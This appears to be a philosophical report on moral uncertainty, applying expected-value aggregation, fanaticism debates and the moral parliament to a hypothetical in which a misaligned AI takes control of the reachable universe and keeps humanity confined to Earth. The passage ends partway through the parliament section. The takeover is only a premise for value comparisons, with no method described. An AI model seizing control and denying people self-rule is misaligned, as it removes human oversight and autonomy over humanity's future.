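# Moral uncertainty and the value of a humanity confined to Earth under AI control

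## The scenario, and how its value can be measured

A person faces moral uncertainty when she has to act without knowing which ethical theory is true. She may find two theories credible that rank her options in opposite orders, and need some way of deciding. Philosophers have proposed averaging the theories' verdicts, holding an imaginary vote among the theories, rescaling them to a common measure, or treating them as parties to a bargain. For most everyday choices the method matters little, because most theories agree. It matters a great deal when vastly more is at stake according to one theory than another, as in the case of humanity surviving on a single planet under the control of an AI.

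Developers build an AI system whose goals differ from theirs (a *misaligned* AI), and it grows powerful enough to take control of Earth and, in time, of every star its machines can reach. It does not kill people. It leaves them Earth and keeps them comfortable, but never lets them leave or regain control. Below, *reservation* refers to this outcome.

Writers on the long-term future have usually counted such an outcome as a disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an AI that creates a future of near-zero value but conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people have conserved giant pandas. The paper classes this as an existential catastrophe, an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025)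 likewise groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. Yet the conserved humans could live long and pleasant lives, better than almost any life today. Ethical theories disagree about how much value depends on scale, and therefore about whether this world is nearly worthless or nearly as good as a world can be.

From here on, we assume that whatever the AI does with the rest of the universe has no value, good or bad. Its machines neither flourish nor suffer, and its projects have no worth of their own. This is a strong simplification. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses futures in which digital beings vastly outnumber biological ones, and if such beings mattered morally, the AI's use of the galaxies could far outweigh anything on Earth, for better or worse. Setting them aside lets us separately assess the value of what humanity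 keeps. We also assume that Earth holds ordinary biological people, not enormous numbers of simulated minds, so the population stays within what one planet can support. Finally, we assume that the arrangement is permanent, with no successful revolt or eventual release.

People confined to Earth lose access to what the philosopher Toby Ord named the *affectable universe*, the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever influence. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) explains that space expands at an accelerating rate, so light that sets out now will only ever reach galaxies that currently lie within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe, and it is constantly shrinking. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord does not call settled. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies in the affectable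 universe, and Forethought puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005) had earlier estimated, in *A Map of the Universe*, that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass 2 × 10²¹ stars. The fivefold difference between these estimates does not affect any argument about the reservation.

### A number from a gamble

Judging how good the reservation is requires comparing it with other outcomes. At one end is the *best future*, in which the reachable universe is used about as well as it feasibly could be. At the other is extinction, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as the end of the human population with no morally valuable successor.

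The reservation's *share of value* is the probability p at which a certain reservation is exactly as good as a chance p of the best future with painless extinction otherwise. This number summarises comparisons between prospects, so it can describe the views even of the many people who find it absurd to call one future "forty per cent as good" as another. Such a person might compare the certain reservation with drawing a ball from an urn of a hundred, where a white ball brings the best future and a black ball brings painless extinction. She thinks the draw is better with 99 white balls and clearly worse with only one. As black balls replace white ones one at a time, starting from 99, her judgment flips at some point. If she finds the two prospects equally good at 80 white balls, then on her view the reservation's share of value is 0.8.

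If extinction has value 0 and the best future has value 1, the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So the share of value is also the reservation's value on that scale. A future is more than half as good as the best one if it is better than a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

The procedure relies on conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The woman must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, she must rank X above Z (transitivity). There must be some probability at which her preference switches, so no outcome can be so precious to her that she would refuse any chance of losing it (continuity). Adding the same prospect to both options must not change which she prefers (independence). Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a reasonable ethical theory can break these conditions,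 for instance by treating some outcomes as incomparable. Someone who has no preference either way for any urn with between 30 and 90 white balls can give at most a range of values. A share between 0 and 1 also requires that the reservation be no worse than extinction, which a theory that values self-rule above life might deny.

The definition concerns which prospect is *better*, and MacAskill separates this, in a note to the collected essays, from which prospect one may choose. A person could hope that humanity gets the urn rather than the reservation and still think it very wrong to gamble with other people's lives. The definition also combines attitudes to scale with attitudes to risk. One person refuses the draw because she thinks that extra galaxies of happy people add little. Another thinks they add a great deal but dreads losing everything. If both reach their tipping point at 80 white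 balls, both get a share of 0.8, even though their reasons differ.

### Theories with and without a ceiling

A *resource-linear theory* is one on which attainable value V is proportional to the quantity of resources R put to the best use, so V = k × R for some constant k. The standard example is the total view in population ethics, on which the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so twice as many stars, used equally well, can support twice as much value. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on such a theory, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future if the other galaxies were put to no especially good use.

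A *bounded theory* is one on which the value of an outcome cannot exceed some ceiling. Forethought gives the form V = f(W), where W is everyone's wellbeing added together and f is a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a convenient choice. It starts at 0, climbs at first almost in a straight line, and then flattens out below 1. Suppose one picks the unit of wellbeing so that the reservation comes out at tanh(1.1), which is about 0.8. Then one can add more star systems, each holding as much wellbeing as the reservation, and watch what the two theories do with them:

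| Star systems, each as well off as the reservation | Linear theory | Bounded theory (tanh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²² | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.976 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.997 |
| 10 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.9999999994 |
| 10²² | 1 | 1, to any precision that matters |

On the bounded theory, the second system is worth much less than the first, and all the systems after the tenth together add almost nothing. On the linear theory, the ten-billionth system is worth as much as the first.

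The appeal of a ceiling comes largely from gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to choose between a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, and a guaranteed *common-sense utopia*, in which about a hundred billion happy, free people at a time live on Earth or, if they choose, beyond it. A linear theory ranks the gamble far above the guarantee. Most people find that hard to accept, and philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh a near-certain large good. Moorhouse and MacAskill report their own intuition that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction if the alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. That intuition implies that common-sense utopia's share of value, as defined above, is greater than 0.001. The share could still be 0.01 or 0.9, so the intuition does not show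 that a small world is nearly as good as a world can be.

### Averaging, and the trouble with units

Someone unsure which of the two kinds of theory is true has a *credence* in each, the probability she gives to its being true. She could act on whichever theory has the highest credence. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord object to this policy in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They point out that a person might have a credence of 10% in her favourite theory and less in each of many others, and could then choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than its rival.

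They prefer to treat uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty. Few cyclists think an unlocked bicycle has even a 5% chance of being stolen on a given day, but they lock it anyway because losing it would be much worse than the trouble of locking it. *Expected-value aggregation*, also called maximising expected choiceworthiness, applies the same reasoning to ethical theories. For each option, it multiplies the value each theory assigns by the credence in that theory and adds the products, then ranks the options by their totals. So a person with 60% of her credence in theories that make option A slightly better than B may still have to choose B if A is disastrous according to the theories that hold the other 40%.

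The sum requires all the theories to use the same units. But a theory of the kind defined above fixes only the order of outcomes and the ratios between differences in value. For example, it might imply that the difference between A and B is three times the difference between B and C. It does not fix a zero or a unit, just as the physics of heat does not determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. This does not affect how a single theory ranks outcomes, but when theories are combined, the choice of units can determine which outcome ranks highest.

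Greaves and Ord show this with two small populations. Population A has 4 people, each with a wellbeing of 50. Population B has 16 people, each with a wellbeing of 25. On the average view, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing, A is better, 50 against 25. On the total view B is better, 400 against 200. Give each view a credence of one half. The expected advantage of B over A is

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5,

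so B wins. But the average view could just as well assign 50 million to A and 25 million to B. Every ranking and every ratio on that view is the same as before. The first term now becomes −12.5 million, the second is still 100, and A wins overwhelmingly. Multiplying the average view's numbers by anything more than 8 is enough to reverse the result. The person has changed none of her beliefs about either view.

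Ruling out such reversals requires an *intertheoretic comparison*, a claim about how large a value difference on one theory is relative to a value difference on another. Greaves and Ord assume that some such comparisons hold, since they consider the averaging method "doomed" without them, but they note that several philosophers, including John Broome, have denied that any exist. A *normalisation* is a rule that puts the values of different theories on a common scale, and there are many candidates.

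### The running example

A single set of numbers will serve to compare the methods. It has two theories, one linear and one bounded, and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Linear theory | Bounded theory |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Reservation | 10⁻²² | 0.8 |
| Best future | 1 | 1 |

The linear figure treats the reservation as one star system out of roughly 10²², which is generous. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a humanity confined to the planet has access to far less energy than a whole system provides. Ordinary human lives are also unlikely to be the most efficient way of turning energy into value, and on a linear theory the best future repeats the most efficient way everywhere. A stricter estimate would be many orders of magnitude lower, but the figure is already so close to zero that this changes little.

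The 0.8 comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill, who give common-sense utopia that value on their two bounded theories purely for illustration. The reservation resembles common-sense utopia in comfort, but its inhabitants cannot leave and do not govern their own future. Philosophers also dispute whether a plausible bounded theory would rate even common-sense utopia so highly. The figure is best read as the bounded theory's most favourable estimate for a humanity living on Earth.

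The credence in the linear theory is either 50%, for someone evenly torn between the two theories, or 1%, for someone almost convinced that value has a ceiling. The rest is in the bounded theory.

The two 1s in the bottom row mean only that the best future is at the top of each theory's scale, not that the two tops are equally high. If they are, averaging gives the reservation 0.5 × 10⁻²² + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with even credences, and 0.792 with 1% credence in the linear theory. If the best future on the linear theory is instead a thousand times as valuable as the best future on the bounded one, the reservation's share of value drops to about 0.0008 with even credences, and to about 0.07 with 1% credence in the linear theory. This effect, in which a theory with low credence determines the result because far more is at stake on it, is called *overpowering*. Advocates of averaging have had in mind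 factors much larger than a thousand.

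## 2003 to 2017: why averaging over theories makes confinement to Earth nearly worthless

Those larger factors come from estimates of how many people could ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* is about what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Stars are already burning energy that could support vast numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay means fewer such lives. But most of that energy will still be there in a few million years, so Bostrom concluded that even a delay that long matters far less than the risk that settlement never happens.

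*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives figures for comparing the reservation with a future in space. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years, it has room for at least 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ more lives. Biological humans spread across the accessible universe could live for at least 10³⁴ years in total. If most future minds were computer simulations of human brains, they could have at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, equivalent to 10⁵² ordinary lives.

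The 10¹⁶ lives on Earth add up to 10¹⁸ years of life. A humanity confined to Earth would therefore have about 10⁻¹⁶ of the years available to biological humans, and about 10⁻³⁶ of the years available to simulated ones. Bostrom does not calculate these fractions. The running example's 10⁻²² falls between them.

Bostrom's ethical premises are deliberately simple. A life usually has positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a person lives or whether she already exists. Together these premises give a resource-linear theory. On that theory, even the Earth-only figure makes extinction extremely bad, since lowering its probability by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average. The estimate for simulated minds makes extinction much worse still, and Bostrom points out that this estimate dominates the calculation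 even for someone who gives it only a 1% chance of being correct.

Bostrom also argues that the amount of resources could matter even on theories that count only particular people. A mind running on a computer might have no fixed lifespan, and the amount of life available to it would then be proportional to the energy it controlled. If that is right, even someone who cares only about people alive when the technology arrives should be dismayed if an AI kept the resources beyond Earth.

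### Survival as an existential catastrophe

Forethought applies Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe to its panda-like humans. Bostrom divides such catastrophes into four classes according to what happens to *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Humanity may go extinct before reaching it, or survive but never reach it (*permanent stagnation*). It may also reach it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed (*flawed realization*), or reach it successfully but ruin its prospects later.

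How Bostrom's categories apply to the reservation depends on who counts as "humanity". Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include the AI. Since the AI reaches technological maturity, the outcome is a flawed realization. In one of his examples, machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. The reservation is the same future with one inhabited planet added. A reader who takes "humanity" to mean biological humans would class it as permanent stagnation instead, since those humans never reach maturity. An AI guarding the reservation would fit one of Bostrom's routes to stagnation, a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

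Stagnation is a purely descriptive category, but a realization counts as "dismally" flawed only if it achieves a small fraction of the value that was possible. The reservation achieves 10⁻²² of that value on the linear theory, which easily qualifies, but 0.8 on the bounded theory of the running example, which does not. So if the AI counts as part of humanity, people with different theories of value can apply Bostrom's definition correctly and still disagree about whether the reservation is an existential catastrophe.

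Bostrom recognises that his concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He advises treating an event as an existential risk whenever it might reasonably turn out to be existentially bad, and he says that exactly how to account for moral uncertainty remains an open question. He also gives a reason to avoid the reservation that does not rely on a linear theory. Humanity may not yet know what is most worth having, so it should keep its ability to find out and act on what it learns. People on a reservation might discover after ten thousand years of reflection that Earth was not enough, but they could do nothing about it.

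For practical decisions he proposes a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, someone who counts the reservation as an existential catastrophe has no reason to prefer it to extinction, because neither outcome is OK.

### The theories Greaves and Ord compare

In 2017, Greaves and Ord worked out what happens when someone averages over theories that disagree about large populations. They considered only *axiologies*, theories about which states of affairs are better than others, and left aside what people may or must do.

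They leave out several kinds of axiology. A theory has to say how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. It also has to be complete and transitive, as the urn comparison required. The value it gives to a world must not depend on which world happens to be the actual one. Greaves and Ord call these limits a serious restriction and explain that they have very little idea how to handle the general case. This leaves the following theories, where *n* is the number of people who ever live and *a* is their average wellbeing:

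| Theory | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Total view | a × n |
| Average view | a |
| Variable value theories | a × g(n), where g rises ever more slowly towards a fixed limit; in a second version a function that also flattens replaces a |
| Presentism | total wellbeing of the people who already exist at the time of choice |
| Necessitarianism | total wellbeing of the people who will exist whatever one chooses |
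| Critical-level theories | (a − α) × n, for some fixed level of wellbeing α |

The variable value theories, which come from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, are the most similar to the bounded theory in the running example. Presentism and necessitarianism are *person-affecting* views, based on the idea that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

Greaves and Ord describe a *content-based* method for comparing the units of these theories, which looks for cases where two theories agree. The total view and presentism, for instance, agree on the value of improving the health of someone alive today, and disagree only about whether people who do not yet exist also count. It is therefore natural to set the two theories' units so that a benefit to a living person has the same value on both. Helping ten future people is then worth ten times as much as helping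 one present person on the total view, and nothing on presentism.

Structural methods ignore what theories are about and rescale their numbers by some formula, for example by making the gap between the best and worst option the same size for every theory. On the *universal scale* approach, each theory comes in many versions that agree about every ratio but differ in how much importance they attach to everything, and a person spreads her credence over these versions. One of them might be what Greaves and Ord call a "hysterical" theory, a version of some ordinary view on which everything matters a million times more. They think it reasonable to give such versions so little credence that they don't decide anything. The total view, however, can dominate an average even without such inflation.

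### Three scenarios

Greaves and Ord first consider adding one person to an existing population. Her life is worth living, but her wellbeing is below average. On the total view, adding her improves the world by exactly her own wellbeing, whatever the size of the population. On the average view, it makes the world worse by the amount she lowers the average, which is tiny in a large population. On variable value theories, the difference she makes also shrinks to zero as the population grows, and on person-affecting views it is zero at any population size.

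Suppose N people have an average wellbeing of 50 and the newcomer's is 25. Adding the newcomer raises the total by 25 and lowers the average by 25 ÷ (N + 1). Someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, who treats one unit of total wellbeing as equal to one unit of average wellbeing, weighs an expected gain of 0.25 against an expected loss of 24.75 ÷ (N + 1). The gain is larger when N is more than 98. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a million raises that threshold to about 99 million, above which the gain is again larger.

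A change of units reversed the verdict in the example of the 4 and the 16 people, but here it only moves the point at which the total view prevails. Greaves and Ord require only that the exchange rate between the theories not change with the size of the population. They note that their result contradicts the common intuition that adding a below-average life is good when few people exist and bad when many do. Hurka built his theories to fit that intuition, but averaging over them together with the total view produces the opposite pattern.

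In the next scenario, the present generation can do something that slightly improves its own life but adds a small risk of extinction, in which case no later generation will exist. On person-affecting views, taking the risk is better by the amount that present people benefit, however long humanity might otherwise have lasted. On the total view, the expected loss is a fixed fraction of the value of the entire future, so it grows in proportion to the number of people who might have lived. If that number is large enough, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, even for someone with very little credence in the total view.

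Their last scenario is the closest to the reservation. People on Earth can make a sacrifice to start settlements on n other planets. Later generations on Earth are equally well off either way, and the settlers' lives are at least worth living. Person-affecting views count against the project because present people make the sacrifice, but the objection is equally strong for ten planets and ten billion. On the total view, the benefit is proportional to n. Without the settlements, humanity lives on Earth indefinitely, as it does in the reservation, although nobody in the scenario prevents people from leaving.

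In all three cases, as the population grows, the stakes on the total view become arbitrarily many times larger than the stakes on any theory that opposes it. So if credence in the total view is above zero, the average always follows the total view above some population size. Because the gap widens without limit, even an action that raises the chance of settlement by a tiny amount can come out ahead if enough planets are within reach.

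Greaves and Ord accept that some theories could resist this. The total view with its sign reversed would, but nobody believes it. In the settlement case, a theory escapes overpowering only if it implies that settling planets is bad and that the harm grows without limit as their number increases. A bounded theory cannot imply this, because it limits how bad an outcome can be. The only plausible candidates Greaves and Ord know of are critical-level theories, on which adding a person improves the world only if her wellbeing exceeds a critical level, α. If α is high, a galaxy full of people whose lives are just worth living could be very bad.

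Critical-level theories combine in a simple way. Suppose a person has 40% credence in the total view, which is the case α = 0, and 10% in a theory with critical level α. Their joint contribution to her average is

0.4 × a × n + 0.1 × (a − α) × n = 0.5 × (a − α/5) × n,

exactly as if she had 50% credence in a single theory with a critical level of α/5. Strictly speaking, it is this blended theory that dominates in large populations, and the total view is a special case. The refinement hardly affects the reservation. The best future is by definition one that uses the universe well, and the lives in it would surely exceed any plausible critical level.

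### Whether real populations are large enough

To check whether a result about ever larger populations has any bearing on the real world, Greaves and Ord suppose that a person divides her credence between the total view and a person-affecting view. They match the units of the two views by assuming that both give the same value to a benefit to a living person.

For the extinction scenario, Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, each living 100 years. That gives 10,000 × 7 billion = 7 × 10¹³ future people, so a sacrifice today that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves 7 × 10⁸ lives on average. They set the sacrifice at 0.1% of the lifetime wellbeing of everyone alive, equivalent to 7 × 10⁶ whole lives. On the total view, the expected benefit is 100 times the sacrifice, so the net gain is 99 times the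 loss on the person-affecting view. Averaging over the two views therefore favors the sacrifice if a person's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

In the settlement case the imbalance is far greater. Greaves and Ord imagine settling one in a million of the planets in this galaxy, about 100,000, for 200,000 years each. Every settlement has a tenth of Earth's population and a quality of life half as good. Measured in centuries of life on Earth, the settlements are worth 100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 million. The loss is a 10% drop in quality of life for one century, or 0.1. So a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement. Greaves and Ord believe that the conclusion would survive much less favourable numbers, such as ten settlements that last a thousand years. It does for most people, but by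 a smaller margin. The benefit falls to 10 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, fifty times the loss, and the required credence in the total view rises to about 2% of the credence in the person-affecting view.

All these figures depend on the content-based comparison. Structural methods aim to give each theory equal influence, and Greaves and Ord accept that overpowering is much harder to produce with them. They do no calculation for these methods and describe the question as wide open.

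### The reservation in the running example

The arithmetic from here on is this report's application of Greaves and Ord's method to the running example. Their paper does not discuss an AI that confines people to Earth.

The linear and bounded theories can both be about happy lives and disagree only about whether their value keeps adding up. A content-based comparison therefore equates the two scales where the population is small. Suppose the reservation is worth 1 unit on both theories. The best future is then worth 10²² units on the linear theory. On the bounded theory, the reservation is worth 0.8 of the best future, so the best future is worth 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 units. Extinction is worth 0 on both.

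For a person with credence c in the linear theory, the expected values are

reservation: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 1 = 1

best future: c × 10²² + (1 − c) × 1.25

The reservation's share of value, p, is the first figure divided by the second:

p = 1 ÷ [c × 10²² + (1 − c) × 1.25].

With even credences the bracket is 5 × 10²¹ + 0.625, and p is about 2 × 10⁻²². With 1% credence in the linear theory the bracket is 10²⁰ + 1.2375, and p is about 10⁻²⁰. The reservation is half as good as the best future when the bracket equals 2. That gives c × (10²² − 1.25) = 0.75, so the credence c is about 7.5 × 10⁻²³.

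| Credence in the linear theory | Reservation's share of value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| one in a million | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻²² | 0.44 |
| 7.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 |

Someone with a credence of 7.5 × 10⁻²³ in the linear theory considers it less likely than a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row. Nobody has grounds for such confidence about a disputed question in ethics. Greaves and Ord suggest that an honest inquirer should probably give the total view a credence of at least 1%, even if she dislikes its implications.

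The bounded theory has almost no influence on these numbers. Suppose that the reservation achieves only 0.01 of the bounded theory's ceiling instead of 0.8. The best future is then worth 100 units on that theory, and at 1% credence in the linear theory the bracket becomes 10²⁰ + 99. The share is still 10⁻²⁰. How close Earth comes to the ceiling makes almost no difference to the share unless credence in the linear theory is almost zero.

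The point at which the two theories are made to agree also matters little. The tanh curve is almost straight at first, so one could equate the values they assign to the first few lives rather than to the whole reservation. The reservation is then worth 1.1 on the linear theory and 0.8 on the bounded one, and the share at even credences falls from 2 × 10⁻²² to about 1.7 × 10⁻²².

Setting the value of the best future equal on both theories, as in the earlier calculation that gave 0.4 and 0.792, makes an enormous difference, but it is hard to justify from the content of the theories. It makes a happy life on Earth worth about 10²² times less on the linear theory than on the bounded one, and it is strange to think that saving a child's life would matter so little if value had no ceiling. Being unsure where to match the scales doesn't help much. Suppose a person splits her credence evenly between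 the two theories, and within the linear theory gives 99% to the version that matches at the top and 1% to the version that matches at Earth. The version matched at Earth has much higher stakes, so it dominates her average, and confinement to Earth keeps only about 10⁻²⁰ of the best future's expected value.

The reservation is still much better than extinction on both theories. The 10⁻²⁰ share compares it with the best future, and that comparison affects how to spend effort. At 1% credence in the linear theory, a project that turns a one-percentage-point chance of extinction into a one-point chance of a reservation is only as good as one that moves 10⁻²² of probability from extinction to the best future. On this accounting, it is almost never worth trying to make a misaligned AI merciful if the same effort could make any difference to whether humans keep control.

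### Fanaticism

Greaves and Ord ask whether conclusions like theirs refute the method that produces them, and agree that some conclusions would. Nobody should set cats on fire because of a tiny credence that doing so is extremely good, and any method that implied otherwise would be wrong. They compare this with *Pascal's Mugging*, Bostrom's story in which an unarmed man asks for a woman's wallet and promises to use secret powers to give her any reward she names. She cannot be certain that he is lying, so if she maximises expected utility, a large enough promise obliges her to hand over the wallet.

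But averaging also gives sensible answers in many cases with small probabilities. People insure their homes although the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord conclude that their scenarios are more like insurance than like the mugging. Credence in the total view should not be tiny, since it is one of the few population theories that a sizeable minority of specialists accept. The recommendations are also not repugnant. Most people already think that extinction would be very bad and that settling space is at worst neutral, so the total view overrides only mild preferences.

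The reservation passes only half of this test. Its low share depends on a credence in the linear theory of 1% or 50%, far higher than the credence that the mugger is honest. But the recommendation is not mild. It is a very clear example of fanaticism, because a person with 1% credence in the linear theory would have to give up a certain, comfortable future for all of humanity in exchange for a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of the best future, with everyone dying otherwise.

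Milder gambles are harder to judge. The same person values a coin toss between the best future and extinction at about 5 × 10¹⁹ units, against 1 for the reservation, although she is 99% sure that the toss is worse (0.625 units against 1). None of the probabilities is tiny. The choice resembles an insurance decision, except that she accepts an even chance of human extinction in return for the protection. Greaves and Ord recommend a conservative change to expected-value reasoning that would affect only cases with extremely low probabilities and extremely high stakes, but they do not say where it should begin.

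Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another implication. The total view entails Derek Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any world of very happy people there is a better one, with far more people, in which every life is barely worth living. Averaging entails a weaker version, on which enough lives barely above the blended critical level can make up for any loss of happiness. This holds for anyone with any credence in the total view or its relatives, even if she finds the conclusion abhorrent. They concede that this looks much more like the mugging. They add that a reader who takes even the settlement result as a reason to abandon averaging is not unreasonable, and that they have not argued against such a reader.

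In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) show why it is difficult to reject fanaticism cleanly. They describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 10⁻²¹, and the person dies that night.

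Anyone who wants to avoid this has to give something up. One option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that a chain of improvements can end in something worse. Another is *timidity*, the view that at some point no increase in the size of a good can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A person who accepts every swap is committed to *recklessness*, the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough good is better than any sure thing, which is nearly the same as what other writers call fanaticism. Among theories that rank gambles by expected value, those with no upper limit on value are reckless and those with one are timid. So the linear theory in the running example is reckless and the bounded theory is timid.

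Timidity has strange results too. In the earlier table, three star systems are worth 0.997 of the bounded theory's maximum, so on that theory it is better to have three for certain than to have a 99.6% chance of all 10²². Beckstead and Thomas argue that such refusals are hard to maintain even for unlikely goods. They describe a mechanism with a 10% chance of being triggered, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. One could redesign it to save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases in which it is triggered and 999 in the other 1%. That looks like a clear improvement. If the change is repeated a thousand times, each time with ten times as many lives saved on success and one fewer on failure, the final design has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who accepts each step must prefer the final design to the original, but on some timid theories it is no better.

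Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that if there is no limit on how good a payoff can be, some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes. They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any certain finite good. A civilisation of such people might spend nearly all its resources on research into infinite value, even if it was almost sure the research would fail.

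Beckstead and Thomas's most important claim for the reservation is that if a person applies expected utility to uncertainty about ethics, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. Let c be her credence in the linear theory. A chance p of a future with N units of wellbeing is then worth at least c × p × N to her, since the bounded theory adds a small positive amount. However small c and p are, some N is large enough to make this exceed the value of any sure good. In the running example, the finite number of reachable stars limits how large N can be, though credence in theories with still higher stakes would start a regress towards ever more extreme ones. Beckstead and Thomas think that either everyone has to live with recklessness, even if the true theory is timid, or something is wrong with handling moral uncertainty in this way.

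Ignoring tiny probabilities would still leave the reservation close to worthless beside the best future. Suppose a person with 1% credence in the linear theory disregards any chance of the best future below one in a million. The reservation's share then rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁶, because she refuses every gamble below the threshold and accepts every one above it. If she applies the threshold to her credence multiplied by the physical probability, the share rises to about 10⁻⁴. To reach even 0.1 this way, she would have to ignore chances of one in a thousand, which people do not ignore when they buy insurance.

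Other philosophers accept fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that its opponents have to turn down intuitively attractive trade-offs. They also have to either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide. Their rankings may depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and they must often ignore how they already know they would rank the options if they learned more. Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is highly plausible compared with these problems. Russell (2021) examines Wilkinson's version of the argument from remote events, and Beckstead and Thomas's version, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies to objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell and maintains that the argument's premises are defensible.

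This debate is mostly about which theory of value is right, and it affects the averaged result less than one might expect. If Wilkinson is correct, people should shift credence from bounded theories to the linear theory, and the share falls from 10⁻²⁰ towards 10⁻²². If he is wrong, they should shift it the other way, but no philosophical argument will bring anyone's credence in the linear theory down to 10⁻²². So someone who thinks confinement to Earth is far better than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of reaching the stars has to object to averaging itself, at least for stakes this unequal, because confidence in the bounded theory is not enough.

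### Following a single theory

In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a simple alternative called *My Favourite Theory*, which is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. It needs no exchange rate between theories because it uses only one, and a theory with 1% credence never affects the choice. Someone who is 99% sure of the bounded theory would put the reservation's share at 0.8, the same as if she were certain of it.

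The drawback is that small changes in credence can have huge effects. At 51% credence in the linear theory the share is 10⁻²², at 49% it is 0.8, and at exactly 50% the policy does not determine it. Greaves and Ord raise two further objections. A person who follows the policy has no reason to find out what other theories imply, even if she finds them almost as credible as her favourite. She also cannot look for an option with broad support, such as one that is nearly ideal on the linear theory and good on the bounded one.

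They also doubt that there is a correct way to count theories. Suppose a person has 40% credence in the bounded theory and 60% in linear theories, divided equally among three versions with different critical levels. If she counts the three as one theory, the linear view is her favourite and the reservation is nearly worthless. If she counts them separately, each has 20%, so the bounded theory is her favourite and the reservation's share is 0.8, even though her beliefs about ethics are the same.

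## 2009 to 2024: the moral parliament and its voting rules

A person who follows only her favourite moral theory ignores the others she finds credible, but if she averages across theories, one she almost entirely rejects may determine her choice. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested an approach in between, in which she imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides.

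A small group of delegates can still get its way on an issue it considers extremely important by giving up influence on other issues. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly do what is best for her, but it might give part of her income to research on existential risks. Bostrom wanted to avoid the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting one's current favourite theory dictate everything. He called the model a metaphor that was not exactly correct and left much undetermined.

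### From metaphor to procedure

Newberry and Ord fill in many of the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In the simplest case, each moral theory gets one delegate per percentage point of credence, for a total of 100 delegates. Common sense determines which options go before the delegates, who then negotiate. They may trade a vote on one decision for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option.

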